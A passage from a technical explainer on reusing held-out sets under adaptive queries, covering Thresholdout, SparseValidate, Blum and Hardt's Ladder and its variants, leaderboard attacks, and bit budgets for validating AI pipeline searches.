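For candidate 1, Thresholdout returns the search-set score, which was already available to the search. Candidate 2 has overfitted the search tasks, so Thresholdout returns a noisy held-out score, and a new γ of −0.8 lowers the working threshold to 3.2. Candidate 3's search-set score is 4.4 points higher than its held-out score. This difference is above the nominal threshold of 4 points, but noise raises the threshold past 4.4, so Thresholdout returns the search-set score. The design allows errors of about this size, because a search-set score that Thresholdout returns may be wrong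 by roughly T.

### Why agreement costs almost nothing

Thresholdout uses the sparse vector technique, a method from the privacy literature, so its privacy loss depends only on the number of queries on which the training and held-out sets disagree. If it instead added independent noise to every answer, every query would add to the privacy loss.

Replacing one held-out task changes each candidate's held-out average by at most 1/n, so the difference from its search-set average also changes by at most 1/n. In a run of candidates that all agree, followed by one that doesn't, if the draw of γ had been larger by 1/n, the working threshold would be higher by the same amount, and every candidate that agreed before the replacement would still agree after it. The same shift in γ is enough for a run of any length. Because γ has scale 2σ, the shift changes its probability density by a factor of at most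 e^(1/(2σn)).

The candidate that disagrees needs an adjustment of its own. The higher threshold and the change in its average could together hide the disagreement by up to 2/n, so its η must shift by that much. At scale 4σ, this costs another factor of e^(1/(2σn)). Releasing the held-out average with noise of scale σ costs e^(1/(σn)). The exponents add up to 2/(σn) for each disagreement, so the whole transcript is differentially private with

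total ε = 2B/(σn).

The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula. The steps need to be followed exactly, because at least one published variant of the sparse vector technique turned out not to be private as claimed. The noise also has to be large enough for the size of the set. With 500 tasks, the settings in the table show the mechanics but provide no useful guarantee, because they give a total ε of 8, which would let one task change the probability of a transcript by a factor of nearly 3,000.

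### The theorem and what its budget counts

Theorem 25 of Dwork and colleagues turns the privacy bound into a statement about true scores. Choose a tolerated error α, a failure probability β and a maximum number of queries k, and set

T = 3α/4 and σ = α / (96 · ln(4k/β)).

If the held-out set is a large enough independent sample, then with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α of the candidate's true score as long as fewer than B candidates have overfitted the search set. A candidate counts as overfitted if its search-set average is more than α/2 from its true score.

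The budget therefore limits how many queries can have a search-set score far from the held-out score, while k limits the total number of queries. A thousand candidates use none of the budget if their search-set scores are close to their held-out scores.

The proof divides the error α among four sources. The threshold contributes 3α/4, γ up to α/24, η up to α/12, and the gap between held-out averages and true scores up to α/8. Subtracting the last three from the threshold leaves α/2, so a candidate with a true gap below α/2 can't use up budget unless one of these limits fails.

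The sufficient size is the n at which the total ε falls to α/8, or 2B/(σ · α/8). (The proof has a second condition, but it is always weaker at these settings.) For an error of 0.1, 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, the calculation is

σ = 0.1 / (96 × ln 80,000) = 0.0000923

n = (2 × 10) / (0.0000923 × 0.0125) ≈ 17.3 million.

The theorem has an alternative formula, based on approximate privacy, in which the set size grows with √B instead of B. Here it gives 849 million items. Either size is sufficient, so the smaller one can be used.

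The number is so large because the noise must be small. At this σ, the noise's basic scale is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because even the largest of 1,000 draws of η must stay within α/12. Noise that small can hide one task's influence, 1/n, only if that influence is far smaller still.

Substituting σ into the formula gives n = 1,536 · B · ln(4k/β) / α². For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound require only about 530 tasks. A team that drew a fresh set of 530 for each of 1,000 adaptive queries would need 530,000 tasks, while Thresholdout's guarantee with a budget of 10 requires about 33 times as many. At that budget, the guarantee requires fewer tasks than fresh sets only after about 32,000 queries. At a million queries, it requires 28 million tasks and fresh sets require 875 million. The theorem guarantees nothing for a 500-task validation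 set, because even with 200 queries and a budget of 1, the formula gives an error of more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem's growth rates are more impressive than its constants. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) counts this quadratic limit as a weakness. At the error and confidence used above, the √B formula behind this limit becomes the smaller of the two formulas only when the budget exceeds about 29,000.

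Dwork and colleagues say that the parameter values in their proof are not meant to be applied directly, and they used lower ones in their experiments. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) measured how pessimistic the proven bounds are. They ran an adversarial series of queries on 5,000 items and compared the errors it caused with the best bounds they could prove. When normally distributed noise was added to every answer, the errors and bounds were within a factor of 2.5 of each other, even at 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap was large and grew with the number of queries. Thresholdout probably works on much smaller sets than its theorem requires, although a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

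### Two experiments on synthetic data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a version of Freedman's simulation. They generated 10,000 points each for the search set and the held-out set. Each point had 10,000 attributes, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin. The labels were independent of the attributes, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%.

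The simulated analyst followed a common procedure. It measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both the search set and the held-out set, and kept the attribute if the two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero. From these it selected up to 500 attributes with the largest search-set correlations. It built a classifier that multiplied each selected attribute by the sign of its correlation and summed the results, then scored the classifier on the same held-out set.

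With 500 attributes, the accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout was over 63%, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point across 100 runs. Accuracy on the search set was also over 63%, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

The figure follows from the arithmetic of the boosting attack. About 16% of normal draws fall more than one standard deviation above zero, so about 2 × 0.16², or 5%, of the 10,000 attributes pass the check on both sets by luck alone. These roughly 500 attributes favor the correct label on the held-out set by an average of 1.53 standard deviations each, and combining them gives an expected accuracy of Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%.

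The researchers then ran the same recipe with Thresholdout answering every question about the held-out set, at a threshold of 0.04. Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, describes the accuracy Thresholdout reported as close to 50%. Two estimates of a zero correlation, each from 10,000 data points, typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold, so most attribute checks would return the search-set value. The analyst learned little about which attributes looked good by chance on the held-out set, so the finished classifier could not exploit those chance patterns. When the classifier's accuracies on the two sets differed by less than 4 percentage points, the accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by up to 4 percentage points.

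A method that always answered "50%" would do equally well on this test, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some attributes predicted the label. They shifted the averages of 20 of the 10,000 attributes by 0.06 towards the label. An ideal classifier using only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its actual held-out accuracy showed essentially no overfitting.

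The theorem doesn't cover these experiments because their parameter values were too low and their noise was Gaussian instead of Laplace. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that similar guarantees hold for Gaussian noise in many privacy applications, "although not for ours". Privacy researchers have since proved bounds for a Gaussian version of the sparse vector technique. The evidence also comes from only one procedure, applied to data whose points were independent.

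### SparseValidate: exact answers, one bit at a time

Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, adds no noise. The search can submit any yes/no question about the held-out set as a whole, such as "Does this candidate's held-out score differ from its search-set score by more than 10 points?", and receives the true answer. The team limits the number of questions to k and the number of yes answers to B. The algorithm stops answering when either limit is reached.

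Its guarantee comes from the description-length theorem. If the i-th question were fixed in advance, let its chance of a yes on a randomly drawn held-out set be at most β. The earlier answers contain at most B yeses, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

ℓ = C(i, 0) + C(i, 1) + … + C(i, B),

where C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of i answers are yes. The adaptively chosen question then has a chance of at most ℓ · β of getting a yes. If the team words its questions so that a yes would be rare for a candidate that hadn't overfitted, a yes remains good evidence of overfitting throughout the search.

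For 1,000 questions and at most 10 yeses, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible transcripts. Combining this count with Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,000 held-out averages are within 10 points of the true scores with 95% confidence if

n ≥ (ln(2.7 × 10²³) + ln 40,000) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 3,200.

A simpler condition in the paper, n ≥ B · ln k / α², gives about 6,900. Both are far smaller than 17 million, but the comparison makes SparseValidate look better than it should, because Thresholdout's 10-point error includes the error from its threshold, only gaps of more than 5 points count against its budget, and it returns a corrected score after each disagreement.

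SparseValidate can match the first two properties with about 52,000 items by flagging differences of more than 7.5 points and keeping held-out averages within 2.5 points of true scores. Dwork and colleagues also describe a version whose answers can take several values. Giving each flagged candidate a held-out score rounded to one of ten levels raises the requirement to about 70,000 items. At this scale, counting transcripts therefore gives the same guarantee as Thresholdout's theorem with about 1/250 of the data.

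SparseValidate can also answer questions that Thresholdout can't. Thresholdout requires each task to have only a small effect on the quantity it compares, which is true of an average of scores between 0 and 1. But a team might ask whether the candidate's most expensive held-out task costs more than twice as much as its most expensive search task. A single task could decide the answer, which rules out Thresholdout, but SparseValidate can still be used because this doesn't make the transcript any longer.

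### What a pipeline search has to supply

Thresholdout needs a search-set score for every candidate, so the team has to run each pipeline on both sets. The search set also has to be large enough, and similar enough to the held-out set, for its scores to be good estimates. Suppose the search set has 110 tasks, as in the searches by Wang and colleagues, and the held-out set has 500. For a candidate that has a true score of 50% and has not overfitted, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a 4-point threshold without noise would flag it about 45% of the time. If the search tasks are older or easier than the held-out ones, a constant difference between the sets can use up the budget even when no candidate has overfitted.

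A search that reads its own failed attempts will tend to overfit the search set, and each new candidate tends to inherit the overfitting of the one before it. If the current pipeline's search-set score is 15 points too high, the scores of most small edits to it will be too high by about the same amount, so ten queries can exhaust a budget of 10. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) compares search-set gains with held-out gains in 16 settings of an AI-run search, and reports overfitting that selection on a validation set did not reliably prevent.

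Dwork and colleagues mention two adjustments that can reduce budget use. One is a one-sided version, which for scores tests only whether the search-set average is too high. Candidates that do unexpectedly well on the held-out set then use no budget, though the team may never learn that their search-set scores are too low. The other adjustment follows from the theorem, which allows the first estimate to come from any source, not just the search-set average. After the second query in the table, for example, the team knows that a pipeline with a search-set score of 63 has a held-out score of about 55.7. If an edit raises the search-set score to 64, the team can submit 56.7 as its estimate for the new version. This adds no privacy loss because it uses only answers that Thresholdout has already released. A series of overfitted candidates, each edited from the last, might then use one unit of budget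 instead of one per edit.

The theorem also assumes that the held-out tasks are independent draws. Software-repair tasks from the same repository may not be independent, since a pipeline that handles one project's test setup may pass many of that project's tasks. A team can treat each repository as one item and average the scores within it, but n then becomes the number of repositories, which may be a few dozen.

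Thresholdout requires the team to fix k and B before the search starts, which *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) identifies as a drawback. The paper's alternative measures how varied the functions tested so far are and stops the search when that measure grows too large. In a comparison with B = 1, the paper calculates that this method needs almost a thousand times less data than Thresholdout. A team that does use Thresholdout can overestimate k with little effect on the required size of the held-out set, which grows only logarithmically with k but in direct proportion to B.

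The team should decide in advance what to do when the budget runs out. It can end the search and report the best candidate so far, or bring in a fresh held-out set with a new budget. If it reads exact scores from the old set or raises B, the original guarantee no longer covers the answers that follow. Rogers and colleagues designed Guess and Check, which tests guessed confidence intervals, partly to avoid this abrupt stop. A failed guess makes later guesses harder to confirm, because the method has to allow for more possible transcripts. The method stops only when the held-out set can no longer support an interval as narrow as the analyst requests.

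## How does the Ladder keep a running best score truthful?

Thresholdout is designed to return an accurate score for every candidate until its budget runs out. Many searches need less because they keep only the best pipeline found so far. They need an accurate score for that pipeline and a way to tell whether the newest candidate beats it. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder for this narrower task. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score, so a "submission" in this literature is a query on one candidate.

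### Leaderboard error

Suppose a search submits k candidates, and after the t-th one the leaderboard shows a posted score R_t. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as

max over t ≤ k of | (highest true score among the first t candidates) − R_t |.

If the leaderboard error is small, the posted score is not much higher than the best candidate so far would get on fresh tasks, and no candidate submitted so far would do much better there than the posted score. Candidates that never took the lead don't need accurate scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle.

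The definition is weaker than requiring an accurate answer to every query, and the difference is enough to avoid the limit of about n² adaptive queries. The proofs of that limit need an adversary who receives a usable answer to each query, whatever its value. A leaderboard can instead repeat the old record when a candidate fails to beat it, which reveals only that there was no new record. The number of records is also limited because scores stop at 100%. If each record must beat the last by at least 2 points, there can be at most 51 records, however many candidates the search submits.

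### The Ladder on six submissions

The team chooses a step size η before the search begins. The Ladder then handles each candidate as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's empirical score on the validation set.
2. If it exceeds the posted score by more than η, or if it is the first candidate, round it to the nearest multiple of η and post the result.
3. Otherwise, leave the posted score as it is and return that.

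Here is a run on 500 tasks with a step of 2 points. The search sees only the last column.

| Submission | Empirical score | Score needed | New record? | Posted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4 | none | yes | 52 |
| 2 | 53.2 | above 54 | no | 52 |
| 3 | 54.6 | above 54 | yes | 54 |
| 4 | 49.8 | above 56 | no | 54 |
| 5 | 55.8 | above 56 | no | 54 |
| 6 | 57.2 | above 56 | yes | 58 |

Submission 5 scored 1.2 points higher than submission 3, and submission 4 scored almost 5 points lower, but the Ladder gave submissions 4 and 5 the same reply. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the difference, leading the search to build on submission 5 and drop submission 4. The Ladder withholds that information because a difference of about a point on 500 tasks may be luck, so it also misses some real improvements of that size.

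Unlike Thresholdout, the Ladder never has to refuse a query. It doesn't need a search-set score for each candidate either, so a team can use it when its search set is small or differs from its validation set.

### Counting what the Ladder can reveal

The proof uses the transcript-counting argument from the description-length theorem. Fix everything about the search except the validation set. The search then forms a tree, with a branch at each submission for every reply the Ladder could give. Most replies repeat the old posted score, so a short description is enough to locate any candidate in the tree. It gives the candidate's position in the sequence, plus the time and value of each record before it. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

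B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits,

so the tree contains at most 2^B candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability that any of their empirical scores is off by more than ε is at most 2 · 2^B · exp(−2nε²). When none is, the posted score is within ε + η of the best true score so far. The extra η covers the rounding and the improvements that were too small to post.

With 200 submissions to a set of 50,000 items and a step of 3 points, B is about 520 bits, whereas 200 exact scores could carry over 3,100. At 95% confidence, ε is 6.0 points, so the leaderboard error is at most 9.0 points. For the same numbers of items and queries, the best guarantee with added noise was 15 points, and splitting the data into fresh parts gave 13, but those two methods score every candidate, while the Ladder scores only the leaders. With 500 tasks and 200 submissions, no step size brings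 the Ladder's guarantee below about 43 points.

A smaller step makes the posted scores finer but allows more records, which increases B and therefore ε. The notes *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* find the best compromise by setting ε and η equal. Since nε² must be about as large as (1/η) · log(k/η), this gives η³ ≈ log(k/η)/n. In Blum and Hardt's theorem, the leaderboard error is then at most on the order of

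(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, whereas the worst-case error with exact scores grows with √k. However, the Ladder's bound shrinks more slowly as the number of tasks, n, increases. Halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks with the Ladder, compared with four times as many for candidates fixed in advance.

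Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can have an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even when the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. They consider k candidates, one of which is slightly better than the rest. A sufficiently accurate leaderboard would reveal the better one by a jump in the score when it was submitted. With too few tasks, no method can tell which candidate is better, so no leaderboard can be that accurate.

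The upper bound may partly explain why ordinary practice often works better than the worst-case theory predicts. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who uses the held-out set only to check whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect simulating the Ladder. A search that also uses the scores of failed proposals to choose the next one loses this protection.

### Letting the data set the step

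A fixed step is hard to choose before anyone knows how good or how similar the candidates will be. Blum and Hardt therefore give a parameter-free version, which stores the leader's result on every task. For each new candidate, the Ladder subtracts the leader's result from the candidate's on every task and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. It posts the new score if the average improvement exceeds s/√n, which is one standard error. This is a paired t-test, which compares two systems on the same items so that differences in item difficulty cancel out.

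A candidate needs a smaller gain to replace the leader when the two have similar results on individual tasks. On 500 tasks, an edit that changes the outcome on 20 has to gain more than 0.9 points. Fixing 13 tasks and breaking 7 is enough, but fixing 12 and breaking 8 isn't. An edit that changes 100 outcomes has to gain more than 2 points, for instance by fixing 56 tasks and breaking 44.

Blum and Hardt describe their use of the test as "primarily heuristic". A hurdle of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so a useless edit would pass roughly one time in six. That figure assumes the candidate was chosen independently of the validation set, which is no longer true after the first reply. The Ladder also repeats the test at every submission without correcting for the number of tests. The theorem for the fixed step doesn't apply to this version.

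Later the same year, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) described an attack that exploits the shrinking hurdle in a contest with yes/no labels. The attacker submits a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each later submission. If both changes are right, the list gains two correct answers. That clears the hurdle, which is about √2, or 1.4, for two submissions that differ on two answers, so the Ladder posts the new score and the attacker learns two labels. Changing one answer at a time would fail, because the gain and the hurdle would both be exactly one. A pipeline search could run into the same weakness by accident if it proposes many narrow rules that each affect two or three tasks.

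### A simulated attack and a real competition

Competitions already had a partial defence. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, divides its test items into a public and a private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases them without labels, so entrants predict every item without knowing which part it belongs to. Kaggle scores every submission on both parts, but the public leaderboard shows only the public score during the competition. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end, and these decide the winner. The public part therefore serves as a validation set and the private part as a sealed test set. This protects the final ranking but leaves the public leaderboard open to overfitting. Kaggle countered that mainly by limiting how often teams could submit.

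Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free Ladder in two experiments with opposite aims. In the first, they tried to break it with a strengthened version of their simulated boosting attack on 4,000 public labels. The Ladder gives no information about a random list that sets no record, so the attacker let only the record-setting lists vote. The posted score still stayed within the range that the best of k random lists would reach by chance. Kaggle's method showed a strong bias, even with scores rounded to about 1.6 points.

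The Ladder resists the voting attack because each record makes the next one harder to set. Even with no hurdle, 1,000 random lists set only seven or eight records on average, and a vote among so few lists gains little. With exact scores, about 500 lists would vote, and the approximate formula for the attack gives an inflation of 11 points on 4,000 labels. By comparison, the best of 1,000 random lists is typically 2.6 points above chance.

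Blum and Hardt's second experiment tested whether the Ladder hides too much to be useful. They used the files from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest. According to KDnuggets' announcement, *Competition* (2011), entrants competed for a $5,000 prize by predicting from anonymised information about photo albums whether a human evaluator would mark the albums as good. The contest had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. The 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, of which 1,785 could be processed.

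Blum and Hardt recomputed both leaderboards with the Ladder in place of Kaggle's method. Among the top ten on the private leaderboard, the sixth and eighth entries swapped places, and on the public leaderboard, the fifth to seventh changed order. To judge whether such changes matter, they compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private items. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it. The data therefore mostly did not determine the ranking that the Ladder altered.

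This result is weaker evidence than the attack. The contest had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent, and the top entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. The test also replayed submissions from people who had seen Kaggle's exact scores. They might have made different and perhaps worse choices if most of their submissions had returned an unchanged score. Blum and Hardt name a trial in a live competition as an open question.

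### Competitors with many accounts

A leaderboard for many teams needs more than one running best. Blum and Hardt suggest giving each team its own Ladder, which assumes that no competitor holds several accounts. Their more conservative alternative avoids this assumption by giving each rank on the leaderboard a Ladder and testing new submissions against all of them.

Zheng showed that if the assumption fails and each competitor has M accounts, the bound on the error becomes (M · log k / n)^(1/3). M is outside the logarithm because each account starts from the bottom and sets its own record scores. The Ladder always posts an account's first score, so a competitor who opens a new account for every submission learns as much as they would from an ordinary leaderboard. With 1,000 accounts on a set of 1,000 labels, the boosting attack raised the attacker's score from 50% to about 80%.

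An attacker with two accounts can recover the answer key from a leaderboard that shows exact ranks, even if it hides all the scores. The attacker submits a random list of answers from account A, then submits the same list from account B with one answer flipped. The order of the two accounts reveals which answer is right. The attacker then uses the lower-ranked account to submit the leader's list with a different answer flipped. If that account takes the lead, the new answer is right; otherwise the old one was. Repeating this for the remaining answers takes about one submission per label. To prevent this attack, a leaderboard has to show entries with close scores as tied.

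Parallel branches of a pipeline search can act as separate accounts. If a team runs ten searches in parallel on one validation set, gives each its own running best and lets them share results, M is 10. The team can avoid this by keeping a single running best for all ten, so that a candidate gets a new score only if it beats the best score so far across all of them.

Zheng also simplified the Ladder by dropping the separate margin. The leaderboard shows the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. On the six submissions above, it would show 52, 54, 54, 54, 56 and 58. The proof needs fewer bits because a large jump is encoded as several one-step jumps at the same submission, so its height doesn't have to be encoded separately. For 200 submissions to 50,000 items, this lowers the bound on leaderboard error from 9.0 points to 6.3. For 1,000 submissions and an error of 10 points,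 it requires about 16,000 items. Thresholdout's theorem required 17 million for the same error and number of queries, though it guaranteed accurate scores for all the candidates.

Zheng was still concerned about how many labelled items the Ladder needs. Keeping the error to one percentage point requires a million items if constants and logarithms are ignored, and about 11 million under the full formula with 200 submissions. Zheng suggested that an organiser with that many labelled items might do better to give them to the competitors as training data. However, Zheng had found no attack that caused as much error as the bound allows, so the Ladder might perform better than its guarantee.

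### Adding noise to the rungs

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error by making the Ladder random. The Shaky Ladder adds Laplace noise to both the candidate's score and the hurdle before comparing them, and adds fresh noise to a record before posting it. This is the sparse vector technique again, so only records add to the privacy loss. The posted score has the same role here as the search-set score in Thresholdout.

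To keep each comparison private at level ε, the noise and the step size λ must be about 1/(εn). A step of λ allows about 1/λ new best scores, so the total privacy loss, which limits the overfitting, is about ε/√λ. The leaderboard error is roughly the sum of this loss and the step, and it is smallest when the two are about equal, at ε = n^(−3/5). This gives the new rate, an error on the order of n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms. Halving the error now takes 5.7 times as many items instead of eight times as many.

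The gain is only theoretical for any task set a team is likely to have. With the constants in the proof, 200 submissions to a set of 50,000 items give an error bound greater than 1, which exceeds the full range of possible scores. Hardt notes that the settings were chosen for the proof and may not be good choices in practice.

The paper's other result explains why the original Ladder can't do better than the cube root. Hardt calls a leaderboard faithful if the scores it posts are usually within 1/(2√n) of the empirical ones. The fixed-step and parameter-free Ladders are both faithful, and Hardt proves that no faithful leaderboard can achieve an error of smaller order than n^(−1/3). The proof uses a stronger attack than ordinary boosting, which soon stops receiving new scores from the Ladder because random lists rarely beat the record. The stronger attack assumes that the attacker already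 knows the answers to an easy part of the questions. The attacker gets many of these wrong on purpose at first and corrects a few with each submission, so every new list of guesses on the hard part starts near the record and a slightly lucky one beats it. With steps of n^(−1/3), there is room for about n^(1/3) such records, and a majority vote over that many lists inflates the score by about √(n^(1/3)/n), which is n^(−1/3).

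The number of queries that the shifting allows depends on the step size, so Hardt simulated the effect of noise on a plain majority-vote attack. Without noise, the attack was very effective. Noise about three times as large as the chance scatter of a random list's score mostly neutralised it, which is less noise than the theorem would require. On 500 tasks, that scatter is 2.24 points, so the noise would have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points and would hide most of the improvements a pipeline search makes.

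Hardt shows how to use an accurate leaderboard to answer arbitrary adaptive queries. The method adds an artificial handicap to a query and lowers the handicap in small steps until the leaderboard reports a new best score. The handicap at that point reveals the query's average. A leaderboard whose error shrinks faster than n^(−2/5) would therefore improve on the best known methods for answering a modest number of general queries, a problem on which researchers had long been stuck. Hardt nevertheless conjectured that a rate of √(1/n) might be achievable.

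### Replying with one bit

Bertran and colleagues went in the other direction and removed the score from the reply. In their version, the team fixes a maximum number of queries T and a maximum number of improvements K. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Score the new candidate on the validation set.
2. If it beats the running best by any amount, make it the new running best and reply "improved".
3. Otherwise, reply "not improved".
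4. Stop after T queries or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The method uses a cap on improvements instead of a margin and rounding. Without the cap it would be unsafe, because an attacker who submits labels could flip one answer at a time and learn from each reply whether the flip was right. A cap of seven improvements stops this after six corrected answers, since the initial list counts as the first improvement.

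The bound comes from counting the possible transcripts at each improvement. The first candidate has nothing to beat, so its reply is always "improved". To specify the search up to the j-th improvement, one only has to say which of the remaining T − 1 queries produced the other j − 1. That leaves at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possibilities. The team divides its tolerated failure probability δ among the checkpoints, for example equally, so that each gets δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical score of every running best is then within

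√( ln(2 · N_j · K/δ) / (2n) )

of its true score. Bertran and colleagues use 5,000 validation items, 50 queries, seven improvements and 95% confidence. Their formula gives these margins:

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 |

Accounting for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the margin of a single candidate. On the running example's 500 tasks, the same budgets give a margin of 7.5 points for the first running best and 14.9 for the seventh. A late candidate therefore has to score far above an early one before their intervals separate. Because all the intervals hold at once, the team can then conclude that the later candidate is better.

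For tasks with pass/fail results, a sharper inequality narrows the intervals with no drawback. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a true score of 50%. At a validation accuracy of 94%, Bertran and colleagues' last interval shrinks from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above.

The team has to fix T and K before the search begins. If it picks the budgets that give the narrowest interval after seeing the transcript, the bound no longer holds. The exact scores also have to stay hidden from the search until it ends, since feeding back even one would add transcripts that the formula doesn't count.

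Any improvement counts in this version, so a few edits that each fix one more task by luck can use up the seven improvements before the search finds anything substantial. Requiring a margin in step 2 would prevent some of this, and the bound would still hold because the reply is still one bit. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments did about as well with one-bit replies as with full scores.

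## How many selection queries can a held-out task set absorb?

How many queries a held-out set can absorb depends on how much each answer reveals. The description-length theorem sets the limit in bits. With 500 tasks, a tolerated error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the limit is about 9 bits. That is enough to test 550 candidates if they are fixed in advance, but enough for only one exact score if the search then acts on it.

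### The bit budget

Suppose the answers from a held-out set of n tasks can lead a search to at most N different candidates. In the form of the theorem that Bertran and colleagues use, the chance that any of the N has an empirical score more than t away from its true score is at most 2N · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a failure probability d and solving for log₂ N gives

budget in bits = (2nt² − ln(2/d)) / ln 2.

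At 95% confidence, ln(2/d) is ln 40, or 3.69. For 500 tasks and a 10-point margin, 2nt² is 10, so the budget is (10 − 3.69)/0.693 = 9.1 bits, or N = 550. For a 5-point margin, 2nt² falls to 2.5 and the budget is negative, so a set of 500 tasks can't guarantee that margin even for a single candidate the team chose in advance. For 5,000 tasks and a 5-point margin, 2nt² is 25 and the budget is 30.7 bits.

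| Tasks | Bits at a 10-point margin | Bits at a 5-point margin | Bits at a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 500 | 9.1 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 1.9 | none |
| 2,000 | 52.4 | 9.1 | none |
| 5,000 | 139 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 1,437 | 355 | 125 |

Certifying one fixed candidate takes 185 tasks at a 10-point margin and 738 at 5 points. Each extra bit of selection takes ln 2/(2t²) more tasks, or about 35 at 10 points and 139 at 5. A team that only worries about scores being too high can replace ln(2/d) with ln(1/d), which lets the same task set absorb exactly one more bit.

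### What each kind of answer costs

The next table converts two of these budgets into numbers of candidates. Each bound covers every candidate submitted, including the last, whose score the team reads after the search ends.

| Feedback during the search | 500 tasks, 10 points | 5,000 tasks, 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None (all candidates fixed in advance) | 550 | 1.8 billion |
| "Improved" or "not improved", ending at the third improvement | 33 | about 60,000 |
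| "Improved" or "not improved", with no cap on improvements | 10 | 31 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 3 | 7 |
| Exact score | 2 | 3 |
| Exact score on a fresh part of the set each time | 2 | 4 |
| List of the tasks passed | 1 | 1 |

The figures for 500 tasks come from counting the candidates that could appear at each query and stopping before the total passes 550. With exact scores, the first two queries could involve 1 + 501 candidates, and a third would add 251,001.

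With one-bit answers, the first reply is always "improved", so the first two candidates are fixed. Each later reply doubles the number of possible next candidates, so the third can be either of two, the fourth any of four, and the tenth any of 256. Across ten queries, that makes 512 possible candidates in total, and an eleventh query would double that number.

If a cap ends the search at the third improvement, the candidate at any query after the first depends only on whether and when the second improvement has happened. There is one possible candidate at the second query, two at the third, and so on up to 32 at the thirty-third, for a total of 529 including the one at the first query. The limit is 34 queries if the team counts only possible third improvements, of which there are 33 × 32/2 = 528, but a search that ended with one or two improvements would have no certificate. Bertran and colleagues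 divide the failure probability equally among the improvements, which allows only 20 queries here but gives the first two improvements narrower margins of 6.9 and 8.8 points.

No held-out set is large enough to cover a full list of passes and failures, because at a 10-point margin each additional task adds only 0.029 bits to the budget but one bit to the list. Shorter lists also use many bits, since naming five tasks out of 500 takes 38. This theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a search that learns which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke, as the one by Wang and colleagues does.

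### The gap between the guarantee and the attack

The guarantee covers one answer with exact scores on 500 tasks. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack takes about 100 random submissions to raise a 50% score by 10 points on 500 yes/no questions.

An attack by Feldman and colleagues needs fewer submissions. It keeps every list and weights each one's votes by its score, so a list that scores below 50% counts as evidence for the opposite answers. For yes/no questions, the normal approximation used for the boosting attack gives an accuracy of Φ(√(k/n)) here, and about 32 submissions are enough. Feldman and colleagues also cite a result by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi that on the order of n/log n well-chosen queries reveal the entire answer key.

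For yes/no questions and exact scores, the worst-case limit at 500 tasks is therefore between one and about 30 queries. An ordinary search may go well past 30 without a 10-point gap. The guarantee must allow for all 501 possible values of every score, although a pipeline and its edited version usually score within a few points of each other. The attack uses random answers so that each score reveals as much as possible about the key, which a team trying to improve its pipeline has no reason to do. Two searches of the same length on the same set can end with very different overfitting gaps, so no single query limit is right for both.

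### Scores far from 50%, and questions with many answers

Scores near 90% scatter less than scores near 50%, so the same tasks provide a larger budget under the sharper inequality that Bertran and colleagues use for pass/fail tasks. With a final score of p, that inequality replaces 2t² in the budget formula with

p · ln( p/(p − t) ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p + t) ).

For p = 0.9 and t = 0.1, this is 0.0367, compared with 0.02 for 2t². The budget on 500 tasks rises from 9 bits to 21, and a 5-point margin, which was impossible before, now has a budget of 2.5 bits. The team must set its limits using an expected score, because it doesn't yet know the final one. If the final score is closer to 50% than expected, the interval is wider than planned but still valid.

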